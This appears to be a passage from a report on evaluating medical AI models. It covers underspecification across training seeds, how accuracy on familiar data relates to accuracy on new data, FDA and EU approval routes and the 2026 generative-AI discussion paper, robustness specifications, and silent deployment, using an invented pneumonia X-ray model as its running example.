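"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" tested ten versions of a diabetic retinopathy model on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between versions on the new camera than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller number of photographs from the new camera did not easily explain this (p = 0.007). Two versions had almost identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. The published graph scales the AUC differences by the spread on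 the ordinary test set, so it is hard to judge how much they would matter to patients.

The evidence was weaker for ten versions of a model for skin conditions. Accuracy varied more between versions within some skin types than it did overall, but the difference was statistically significant only for type IV (p = 0.03), one of the darker types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. The researchers tested four skin types and call the result exploratory.

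The third model predicts acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, using five random seeds for each of three kinds of network. On the ordinary test set, their scores ranged only from 34.6 to 36.6. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that doctors do not need to diagnose kidney injury. Performance fell and varied more between versions. Two versions that differed only in their seed mostly changed their decisions for different patients. Some change was justified because the removed tests contain medical information, but the amount should not depend on the random seed.

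Simple models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants occur together, so the models differed in which variant they used to represent each cluster. The models did about equally well on British participants, but their results varied far more on participants the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so choosing the model that did best on the British group would hardly have improved predictions for the other group.

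Doing well on one robustness test doesn't guarantee doing well on another either. Among 50 versions of a network for everyday photographs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on clean images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. The versions that did best on one kind of image corruption were not reliably the best on others. Stammel and colleagues' mammography models maintained their performance on blurred images but not on images from new scanners.

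A stress test result therefore applies to one trained model, not to the method that produced it. If the pneumonia company retrains its model with the same code and data, the new version may have the same 90% sensitivity but a different weakness. D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing only the seed probably understates the problem, because developers make many other arbitrary choices.

### Stable but wrong

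It is easier to prove the second direction, that a model can pass robustness tests and fail clinical validation. A model that answers "healthy" for every X-ray never changes its answer because of blur, noise or a new scanner, so its flip rate is zero and it loses no accuracy under any corruption. It also does well in adversarial tests. It is right about the 700 patients without pneumonia in the company's 1,000 X-rays, and it is trivial to prove mathematically that no attack can change those answers, so its certified accuracy is 70%. In a clinic where 2% of patients have pneumonia, its certified accuracy would be 98%, but its sensitivity would still be zero because it misses every patient with the disease.

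Anyone who looked at this model's sensitivity would reject it, but subtler versions of the same fault can go unnoticed. Suppose the pneumonia model flags any haze in the lungs, including fluid from heart failure. It may flag the same patients on every machine and at every level of blur. If the company's reference standard also labels that fluid as pneumonia, a robustness test will show high accuracy under all of these conditions. Similarly, adding noise to the inputs of Epic's first sepsis model would not have revealed the problem with its definition of sepsis.

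Poor calibration can be just as stable. If 55% of patients with a score of 0.8 have pneumonia, whichever scanner is used, a test that measures only the change between scanners will not detect the miscalibration.

A model can also be accurate and stable but still be bad for the department that uses it. The pneumonia model flags 340 of every 1,000 X-rays. If radiologists can read only 200 of those early, they can't tell from the flag which patients to put first. The tool in Nairobi had a similar problem when its advice came too late in the visit.

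Steps that make a model more stable sometimes make it less accurate. In Mouton and colleagues' experiments on tissue images, adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images but lowered it on clean ones. If the acceptance criterion had been 80% accuracy on clean images, the ordinary network would have passed and the more robust one would have failed.

D'Amour and colleagues argue that this trade is not always necessary. If many models are equally accurate, developers can choose one that avoids a fragile pattern without losing accuracy. In a preliminary experiment, they removed the time of day from the kidney model's inputs, and the model did just as well on the ordinary test set. This is compatible with the tissue classifier's result, because the kidney model could get the same information elsewhere in the record, while the tissue classifier apparently could not replace all the information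 in the fragile patterns.

### When familiar data predict new data

The best evidence against treating the two kinds of test as separate is that, in many fields, accuracy on familiar data closely predicts accuracy on new data. *Accuracy on the Line* compares the two accuracies for more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to modern neural networks. Among 219 models that classify everyday photographs, accuracy on a standard test set explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected one, with both accuracies rescaled. For 162 models that classify satellite images, the figure was 98.4%, even though the new images came from later years and the researchers scored each model on its worst region.

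The change of scale uses Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. The relation is then a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b.

With a = 0.7 and b = 0, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data has 82% on new data, and one with 95% has 88%. The researchers show that this kind of line can arise in a simple mathematical setting where the shift weakens the signal or adds noise, in a direction unrelated to the model's weaknesses. An attacker who knows the model can choose a worse direction, and accuracy then no longer follows the line.

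If medical models followed such a line, a company that made its model more accurate on its own data would also make it more accurate at every hospital. The model could still fail at a new hospital, as in the example, where a model with 95% accuracy at home would fail a 90% criterion elsewhere. The company would also have to locate the line, using labelled data from the new setting or, in some cases, how often different models agree on unlabelled data.

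The clearest exception in *Accuracy on the Line* is Camelyon17, a dataset of lymph node images. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this spread, and altering the training images strongly reduced it but did not eliminate it. Some artificial corruptions also weakened the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and new data. With ordinary random noise added to everyday photographs, accuracy on the original photographs explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy on the noisy ones. With noise that had the same statistical structure as the photographs, it explained 93%. The paper also cites work on MRI that found similar linear relationships, so medical images are not always exceptions.

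Later studies found cases where the relation reverses. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, using different seeds and one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all ten networks, the retrained versions that were more accurate at the familiar hospitals tended to be less accurate at the new one. The pattern was much clearer when training also pushed the models to rely on different features. Similar reversals appeared in four of five other datasets.

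Teney and colleagues also explain why others had missed this reversal. It disappeared when they kept only ordinary models with ten passes of training and put all ten networks on one graph. A developer who always keeps the version with the highest tuning accuracy may therefore discard one that would work better at new hospitals. The result does not mean that better models generally do worse there, because accuracy on familiar data varied little among the ordinary models.

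The choice of test data may explain many of the straight-line relationships between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on new data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, audited widely used datasets and concluded that most do not include a shift that makes a shortcut harmful. A model that relies on the shortcut then keeps its advantage on the new data. DeGrave and colleagues had raised a similar concern about COVID-19 detectors that could use the direction of the X-ray beam as a shortcut at every hospital.

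Averages can also hide groups of images on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for such groups and found some that made up more than half of the test set. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article about the research, reports that chest X-ray models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (affecting the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged heart or central chest. The researchers looked specifically for such groups, so the results do not show how often a hospital's patients will resemble one.

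Errors in the data are another possible cause. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relation. Data errors are a particular worry in medicine, where developers often take labels from billing codes or from software that reads radiologists' reports.

A company choosing between two models without data from a new hospital should probably still choose the more accurate one. But the medical exceptions are serious enough that it should not use its own validation result as a substitute for a shift test.

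### Which test catches which failure

The table lists failures with the tests most likely to reveal them and some tests that a model with the same fault could pass.

| Failure | Likely to catch it | Could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy in the intended patients | Test on a representative sample | Repeat measurements |
| Scores that overstate risk | Calibration check | AUC |
| Faulty definition of the disease | Validation by an independent team with another reference standard | Any test that uses the same definition |
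| Weakness on an uncommon machine | Scanner comparison with enough cases | Overall sensitivity |
| Shortcut tied to one hospital | Hospital hold-out; swapping the suspected marks | Test on other patients from the same hospital |
| Errors on blurred or noisy images | Corruption test | Study that leaves out poor images |
| Errors when a blood test is missing | Test that deletes the result; silent deployment | Study that leaves out incomplete records |
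| Errors on tampered images | Adversarial test | Accuracy study of any size |
| Backdoor from poisoned training data | Check of where the data came from | Accuracy study; search for small harmful changes |
| Clinicians who trust wrong output | Reader study; randomised trial | Any test of the model alone |
| No benefit to patients | Randomised trial | Accuracy study; robustness tests |
| Very rare errors | Monitoring of large numbers of patients after release | Most tests of either kind |
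| Gradual loss of clinicians' skill | Long-term record of their work without the model | Most tests of either kind |

A test reliably catches a failure only if it includes enough of the cases where the failure occurs and the tester looks at the result that would show it. A hospital hold-out set with six portable images has too few to reliably reveal a failure on such images, which is the same problem the company's original study had.

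### Failures that both kinds of test can miss

Suppose the pneumonia model misses none of 300 patients with the disease. By the same calculation as for a run of hospitals that all pass, the 95% upper limit on its true miss rate is 0.99%, or nearly 1 in 100. With no errors, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. To show that a dangerous error affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients, the company would therefore need about 30,000 cases without one. No trial described so far had that many patients with the disease.

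Robustness tests can help with a rare condition, but only if someone on the team has thought of it. For example, some people's chest and abdominal organs are reversed, with the heart on the right. The company's 1,000 X-rays may not include anyone with this condition, but a tester can imitate it by mirroring ordinary X-rays.

Other harms develop only after a model has been in use for a while. For example, doctors who rely on a model may gradually get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that began using AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before this change and the three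 months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The AI may have worked well throughout. Doctors using it in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than their colleagues found without it in the same months but fewer than doctors had found before it was introduced. A trial that compared only the two later groups would have shown a gain of about 3 percentage points with the AI. If the same doctors work in both arms of a trial and lose skill because of the AI, the control group's results get worse and the AI looks more effective than it is.

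The study does not prove that AI caused the decline. It was observational, the patients before and after may have differed, and only 19 doctors took part, all experienced. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the later period, against 795 in the earlier one, so doctors may have been more rushed. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect would grow, level off or disappear.

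## What regulators ask for and what authorised devices have shown

Before a hospital can buy the pneumonia model, the company needs permission to sell it. In the United States, the company applies to the FDA. In the European Union, it usually applies to a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has appointed to assess medical devices. The evidence the company needs depends mainly on the legal route, and the most common US route often involves no prospective study.

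### Three routes to the US market

The counts in this table come from *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2023.

| Route | Devices it is for | What the maker has to show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Those similar to a device already on sale | The new device is as safe and effective as the existing one | 668 (96.7%) |
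| De Novo | New types with low or moderate risk | Safety and effectiveness, with no existing device to compare with | 20 (2.9%) |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence | 3 (0.4%) |

To get 510(k) clearance, a company compares its model with a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the company needs data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. It does not need an independent prospective trial, as Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) point out in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

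This comparison can be weak because the two devices may have been tested on different images. Suppose the predicate found 90% of pneumonias in a test set of mostly faint cases, and the new model found 90% in a set of mostly extensive ones. On the predicate's test set, the new model might find only 82%.

Small losses can also add up. If reviewers allowed each new device to be up to three percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, then after four clearances, each using the previous device as its predicate, the newest device could be 12 points less sensitive than the original. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that gaps in evidence spread through chains of predicates, though they did not measure how often this happens.

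The De Novo route can prevent some of this. When the FDA authorises a new type of device, it can set special controls, which are legal requirements that later devices of the same type must also meet, even if they use the 510(k) route. IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, took the De Novo route in 2018. The special controls for retinal diagnostic software require sensitivity and specificity under the expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals. They also require data on how the results vary with the user and the camera, which amounts to a robustness test.

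A 510(k) clearance may therefore rest on strong clinical evidence or on very little. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* shows the range within one specialty. Of 61 devices that had an ordinary 510(k) review, 8.2% reported a formal prospective trial, 72.1% reported a retrospective analysis and 19.7% reported no clinical testing. The makers in the last group relied instead on similarities to a predicate device.

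FDA authorisation means that the agency accepted the maker's evidence for one intended use, under the standard of one regulatory route. It does not show that patients do better with the device, or that the device will work on a particular hospital's machines. The FDA's public summaries often give buyers too little information to judge either. In the study of 691 devices, only 323 summaries gave a sample size, with a median of 300, and only 31 gave demographic details. If 90 of 300 patients had a disease and the device found 81 of them, its sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 82% to 95%.

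### Draft guidance, planned changes and a withdrawal

The FDA also publishes guidance, which sets out its current thinking but does not bind companies. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers parts of both clinical validation and robustness testing. The FDA recommends that companies test the finished model on data independent of its training data, report results for relevant subgroups and state how uncertain the results are. It also asks about repeatability, and lists poisoned training data and deliberately altered inputs among the security threats. The draft sets no minimum sensitivity and no level of blur that a model must withstand. The FDA does not appear to have finalised this guidance yet.

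The FDA's August 2025 guidance covers changes that companies make to their models after authorisation. Suppose the pneumonia company expects to retrain its model on more images from portable machines. It can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the change, explains how the company will retrain and test the new version, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can release new versions that meet the plan's criteria without applying again.

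Such a plan can catch only the failures that its tests detect. D'Amour and colleagues' experiments suggest that a retrained model could meet a target for overall sensitivity and still have a new weakness, so the company should repeat its robustness tests on every version.

On 7 January 2026, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance, which contained the three-part scheme for evaluating medical software. Companies can no longer cite that scheme as the FDA's current advice. The withdrawal repealed no legal requirements, because guidance cannot create them, and the three routes and the special controls are unchanged. The international version of the scheme still exists.

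The scheme never explicitly included a robustness requirement, so its withdrawal did not remove one either. The main loss is probably a shared vocabulary. A company that claims "clinical validation" in an application now has more reason to state what it tested. The January 2025 draft has its own definition of validation, but a draft carries less weight than final guidance.

### The discussion paper on generative AI

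On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices such as medical chatbots. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in policy and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect in applications.

According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) mentions one possible exception, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc's language model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the medical content. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

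The FDA recognises that the traditional approach of testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs may not be practical for generative AI devices (Eglovitch, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). These devices can also change when someone alters the underlying model, the prompts or the user interface (Mondaq, *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

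The FDA suggests rating each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. In Innolitics' account of the paper, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care is high risk, even though both only provide information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the rating. Riskier functions would need more evidence.

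The FDA then describes a two-stage evaluation before release, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. The first stage, benchmarking, is a set of large-scale tests without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements that testers could choose from, depending on the device. Several closely resemble tests from earlier sections.

| Element | What testers would examine | Similar problem or test |
|---|---|---|
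| Recognising emergencies | Urgent advice that comes too late, or that nobody needs | Triage chatbots whose users played down symptoms |
| Staying within scope | Manipulative prompts; long conversations that drift | MedFuzz's misleading patient details |
| Handling quantities | Doses, unit conversions and implausible values | Wrong units in patient records |
| Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rewording, order of inputs | Reworded exam questions and reordered options |
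| Subgroup performance | Demographics, dialects, accents and literacy | Subgroup comparisons in accuracy studies |

The evaluation would therefore explicitly cover robustness, which the withdrawn guidance did not. According to the FDA's summary of a November 2024 meeting, an advisory committee had already recommended that evaluation before release cover repeatability, hallucination rates and stress test results. The committee also warned that makers may struggle to provide this information if their device runs on another company's foundation model.

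The FDA suggests that foundation model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models for device makers to cite in their applications. Testers would still have to evaluate the whole device as users receive it. The results for GPT-4o, which helped clinicians in Nairobi but not members of the public, support testing the whole device.

In the second stage, clinical confirmation, the maker shows that the device works in realistic conditions. The FDA lists five options, in roughly increasing order of rigour:

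- a retrospective test on real patients' inputs
- silent deployment, which the FDA calls shadow deployment
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- review of real cases by clinicians
- a prospective study, which may be randomised

Not every device would need a prospective study. A weakness of the option with actors is that an actor trained to give a complete and consistent history might never leave out important details, as some participants in Bean and colleagues' study did.

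The FDA would also allow a language model to grade a device's answers if the grader is independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. An independent grader can still be inaccurate, and the two language models that graded answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues sometimes disagreed. Innolitics recommends checking the grader against human experts on part of the test set, which would reveal at least some of its errors.

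Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation, writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, and she doubts whether the new terms add clarity. She also thinks the FDA skipped the earlier question of how makers should define what a generative device has to do. Without that definition, they have no basis for choosing acceptance criteria. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would call for.

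### After the comment period

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026), and their advice conflicted.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects to testing for general "competency". It wants the FDA to evaluate specific tasks under defined conditions of use, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and to report where a device performs reliably and where it does not. This proposal is close to this report's definition of clinical validation and would discourage makers from presenting a high exam score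 as proof that a chatbot is safe. However, the FDA's own list already includes many specific tasks, so the disagreement may be partly about the word "competency".

The Chamber also asks the FDA not to assume that a device is riskier just because patients use it directly. Its example is reasonable, since information for a patient to discuss at a future appointment is less dangerous than advice to change a dose today. But a patient usually can't check the output as a clinician can. When a chatbot gives advice that a patient may act on alone, a higher risk rating seems justified until the maker has tested it with real users.

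In a press release on generative AI, the American Medical Association also called for oversight in proportion to risk (AMA). No new FDA policy appears to have followed the comments yet. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away, because key guidance on AI devices came only years after the FDA's first discussion paper in 2019 and its action plan in 2021. In the meantime, individual FDA decisions may set the pattern, as when the agency accepted the first predetermined change control plans in 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them.

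### Clinical evaluation and robustness in EU law

The pneumonia model would fall under two EU laws. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires a planned, continuing clinical evaluation, in which the company collects and assesses clinical data to verify that the device is safe, performs as intended and benefits patients. A notified body reviews this evidence before the company can sell most diagnostic software. EU guidance divides the evaluation of software into nearly the same three parts as the FDA's withdrawn scheme. The regulation also requires software to be repeatable and reliable in its intended use, but doesn't list blur, new scanners or missing blood tests as conditions to test.

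The AI Act of 2024 adds a duty of robustness for high-risk systems, which generally include AI devices that a notified body has to review. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The maker has to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or its surroundings. Where appropriate, the maker also has to protect it against poisoned training data and adversarial inputs.

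Clinical evaluation and Article 15 therefore cover different failures. Clinical evaluation should reveal whether a model has low sensitivity in its intended patients. Article 15 gives the maker a legal reason to check how the model handles noisy or tampered images. Under either law, makers cannot substitute a good result on one for the other.

Medical device makers had until 2 August 2027 to comply with the high-risk rules. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 August 2028. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as software that screens job applicants, the new date is 2 December 2027. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 15 would not apply to them directly.

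Critics consider the robustness duty too vague to follow. Tamponi and colleagues argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that a company can only test robustness once it knows which aspect of performance has to stay stable, which changes the system must withstand and where people will use it. Article 15 specifies none of these. One company could test its system on 100 X-rays with faint noise added, another could test its system on images from five makes of scanner, and both could claim an appropriate level of robustness.

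The EU law covers products as different as X-ray software and hiring software, so it leaves details such as levels of blur to technical standards. Tamponi and colleagues accept that general standards are useful for shared principles and terms, but they find the planned ones too broad and propose additional standards for each field. A standard for chest X-rays could list the scanners, artefacts and severity levels to test, which would make different companies' results comparable. Until such standards exist, what the duty requires depends mostly on how strictly each notified body interprets it.

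### The evidence behind 1,357 devices

Abulibdeh and colleagues tried to find out how many of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 have clinical evidence that the public can check. They followed links from the FDA's pages to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of clinical trials, and searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for each device's name together with terms such as "mortality" and "readmission".

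They found registered trials for 34 devices (2.5%), posted results for 12 and peer-reviewed publications for 12. Only three devices (0.2%) had been tested for their effect on patient-centred outcomes, such as deaths, serious illness or the ability to live independently. Of the 34 trials, 28 had diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure as their main endpoint, and three measured processes such as workflow. Nine had fewer than 100 participants, and only nine reported any results by subgroup. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34.

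The 34 trials do not include every prospective study of these devices, and the study's table classes four of the 34 as retrospective. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed unregistered studies, internal company studies and trials whose links they could not find. A trial that begins after clearance is unlikely to appear in the clearance documents, although the PubMed search might find it once its results are published.

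Other researchers found more evidence by searching different sources. MedTech Dive reported on a 2024 study of devices with validation data, and Hayes (2025), in *Study*, described a review of 903 devices. The table compares both with the two studies already mentioned.

| Source | Devices | What counted as evidence | Devices with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | A linked, registered trial | 34 (2.5%) |
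| *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* | 691 | Prospective data in the FDA's summary | 53 (7.7%) |
| MedTech Dive | 292, all with validation data | Testing in patient care, or on data collected after the study began | 148 (51%) |
| Hayes | 903 | A clinical performance study available at clearance | 505 (55.9%) |

These percentages are compatible because they measure different things. Roughly half of AI devices seem to have had some clinical performance study at clearance, but far fewer had a registered trial that outsiders can follow from protocol to result. Only 22 of the 148 devices in the third row had been tested in a randomised trial.

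The count of three devices is probably more accurate than the count of 34. A company that could show its product saves lives would have strong reason to publish the result, so large outcome trials are harder to overlook than small accuracy studies. But "actually tested on patient outcomes" in the title doesn't mean the three devices improved those outcomes. The count of three also includes only trials whose main endpoint was a patient-centred outcome, so it would leave out a trial with accuracy as its main endpoint and deaths as a secondary one.

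It is also unclear how many of the 1,357 devices should have such a trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort them by risk or by how independently they act, and had no comparison group of devices without AI. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices, some of which may only measure an organ or sharpen an image. Trials as large as MASAI for every device would need about 144 million participants in total. The finding is more worrying for software that makes or strongly influences a diagnosis, but the study does not show how many devices do that.

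### Evidence before release or after it?

In the discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about generative devices before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics argues strongly that it should. A pre-release study tests one version of a device on one group of patients, months before launch, and a small company has to pay for it before earning anything. Monitoring covers the version in use and the patients it is used on, and can reveal failures that nobody predicted.

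A company will also rarely see enough patients before release to rule out very rare errors. Abulibdeh and colleagues want more trials but concede that a version may be obsolete by the end of its trial. The software used in the MASAI trial, for example, now has a newer version.

The main objection is that while the monitoring system gathers data on a model, patients are exposed to its errors. Suppose 100 hospitals use the pneumonia model and each sees 10 patients with pneumonia a week. If the model's sensitivity in practice is 80% instead of the expected 90%, it misses an extra 100 patients every week, or 800 if monitoring takes eight weeks to detect the problem. Silent deployment before release could have revealed the same fault without anyone relying on the output.

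Monitoring can also take much longer than eight weeks. About three years passed between the release of Epic's first sepsis model and the University of Michigan's independent test. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6% were linked to recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. Supporters of monitoring can argue that someone noticed these early faults fairly soon, while opponents can reply that better tests before release might have found them.

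The trade also depends on makers being required to monitor their devices. According to MedTech Dive, the industry group AdvaMed opposes duplicative or prescriptive new monitoring requirements and prefers to rely on existing quality rules and a risk-based approach. If the FDA relaxed its requirements before release and left monitoring largely to the makers, it would lose one safeguard without gaining another. Lenz notes that monitoring duties may require new legal powers. She adds that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but, in her experience, has been reluctant to follow through.

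Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that makers gather evidence in three stages. Before clearance, makers would test their device on varied, representative stored data and report results by demographic group. Around the time of clearance, they would run a prospective study with at least 500 patients in normal clinical work. After clearance, they would run a trial with at least 2,000 patients at several centres and measure patient-centred outcomes.

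The last trial would often be too small. With 1,000 patients in each group, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 6.5%, which is a very large effect for software. To have the same chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 8%, it would need about 3,200 patients in each group, and still more to compare subgroups.

Even this plan leaves the outcome trial until after clearance, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether every maker should have to run a prospective study in real clinical work before clearance. Good stored data and silent deployment may be enough for a device that doctors can easily check. But if a device acts alone or advises patients directly, a prospective study of 500 patients is a small burden compared with the 800 missed pneumonias in the example.

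Senator Bill Cassidy has released a discussion draft of a bill that would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. This could get improved versions to patients sooner, but reviewers would need test results for each version. Cassidy's committee is accepting comments on the draft until 1 December 2026.

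## Combining the tests before and after release

Blur, cropping, a new scanner and a wrongly labelled file can affect an X-ray to many degrees and in many combinations. No company can test its model against all of them, so someone has to choose which conditions to test. Xian and colleagues propose that developers write down this choice in advance in a "robustness specification".

### Writing a robustness specification

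Each entry in a specification lists a likely cause of degradation and the performance measure that must stay acceptable when it occurs. A specification for the invented pneumonia model might begin like this.

| Likely change | Measure to protect | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Portable machine | Sensitivity | Lower confidence limit above 80% |
| Motion blur up to level 2 | Sensitivity | Falls by no more than 5 points |
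| New processing software on the same machine | Share of X-rays flagged | Changes by no more than 3 points |
| Fluid from heart failure | Specificity | Lower confidence limit above 75% |
| X-ray of another body part | Refusals | Model refuses at least 99% |

In one example, Xian and colleagues describe tests for a chatbot that helps people choose over-the-counter medicines. Its developers would test how it handles conversations of up to 12 turns, missing patient information, dosage limits, drug interactions, typing errors and questions about drugs that do not exist. They would also check that it refuses requests for prescription drugs. A tester could turn each of these into a small set of questions. But the example has no pass marks, so two companies could both claim to have followed it and have very different error rates.

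Xian and colleagues call tests of this kind priority-based. Adversarial tests usually take a different approach and allow every change within a fixed distance of the original input. For text, that distance is often the number of character edits. Changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg takes one edit and could be dangerous. If a patient writes "my tummy has been killing me since Tuesday" instead of "abdominal pain for three days", the change takes dozens of edits but hardly alters the meaning. A limit of five edits would include the dose change and exclude the patient's rewording.

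Distance limits are still useful because a program that searches within them may find a weakness that nobody would have put on a list. The two approaches also overlap, since some realistic changes are small. But a company that can afford only one set of tests will probably learn more about its patients from the priority list.

Few developers have done either kind of testing thoroughly. In Xian and colleagues' survey of foundation models, 31% had no robustness test, only 5.9% had results on shifted data, and only 3.9% had results on synthetic data. These percentages fit a total of 51 models, so 5.9% would be three models.

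Xian and colleagues also suggest using incident reports to expand the specification. If a hospital finds that the pneumonia model flags patients with a pacemaker, the company can add pacemakers to the specification and test every later version for this failure.

### A plan for the pneumonia model

The company can now decide the order of its tests. The new hospital in this plan takes 50 eligible X-rays a week, 10 of them from patients with pneumonia.

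| Step | Data | Pass mark | Failure it targets | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stress tests on the locked model | Stored X-rays kept apart from step 2, including 200 pneumonias from portable machines | Every line of the specification | Weakness under a named condition | Retrain and start again, or narrow the intended use |
| 2. Clinical validation | 1,000 adults from emergency departments, 300 with pneumonia, with the full reference standard | Lower limits of sensitivity and specificity above 85% | Low accuracy in the intended patients | Do not release; find the cause; recruit new patients for the next attempt |
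| 3. Silent deployment at the new hospital | Every eligible X-ray for eight weeks, about 400 in all | At least 68 of 80 pneumonias found; no more than 20 flags a week; 95% of results within 10 minutes | Faulty data feed; wrong threshold for this hospital; too many flags | Repair the feed or reset the threshold, then run a new silent period |
| 4. Live use with monitoring | Weekly counts, radiologists' reports and a re-read sample | Counts within limits set during step 3; sensitivity not clearly below 90% | Changes over time | Investigate; hide the flags if patients are at risk |

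Stress tests come first because they are cheap and because a failure usually leads to retraining. If the company ran the clinical study first and then retrained, it would have paid for a study of a model it no longer sells. The invented model, which found only 3 of 6 pneumonias on portable images, would probably fail at this stage. To pass, it would have to find at least 172 of the 200 portable cases, and a model with a true sensitivity of 50% would find about 100.

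A retrained version that repeated the original result in step 2 would pass, with lower limits of 86% for sensitivity and 88% for specificity.

The pass mark of 68 in step 3 is lenient because one hospital supplies so few cases. It gives a lower limit just above 75%. A model with a true sensitivity of 90% at that hospital would pass about 95% of the time, but one with a sensitivity of 80% would still pass about one time in six, so the hospital must keep checking after the flags go live.

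### What silent deployment has caught

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that almost did not get past this step. The model reads ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicts which kidneys have a blockage that needs surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-back images from the original dataset but 0.50 in the silent trial, where it predicted a blockage in every kidney.

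The team first suspected a difference in the patients, who were younger than the original group and had more blockages on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEG files, which lose some detail through compression, and the new ones were PNG files, which don't. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUC rose to 0.84. A standard corruption test adds compression, so it would probably have missed this failure, which occurred when compression was absent.

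Kwong and colleagues had used the first silent trial to find the fault, so that trial could not also show that the repair worked. They retrained the model with the new data included and tested it on a second silent dataset, where its AUC was 0.92. Specificity was still only 52% at the chosen threshold.

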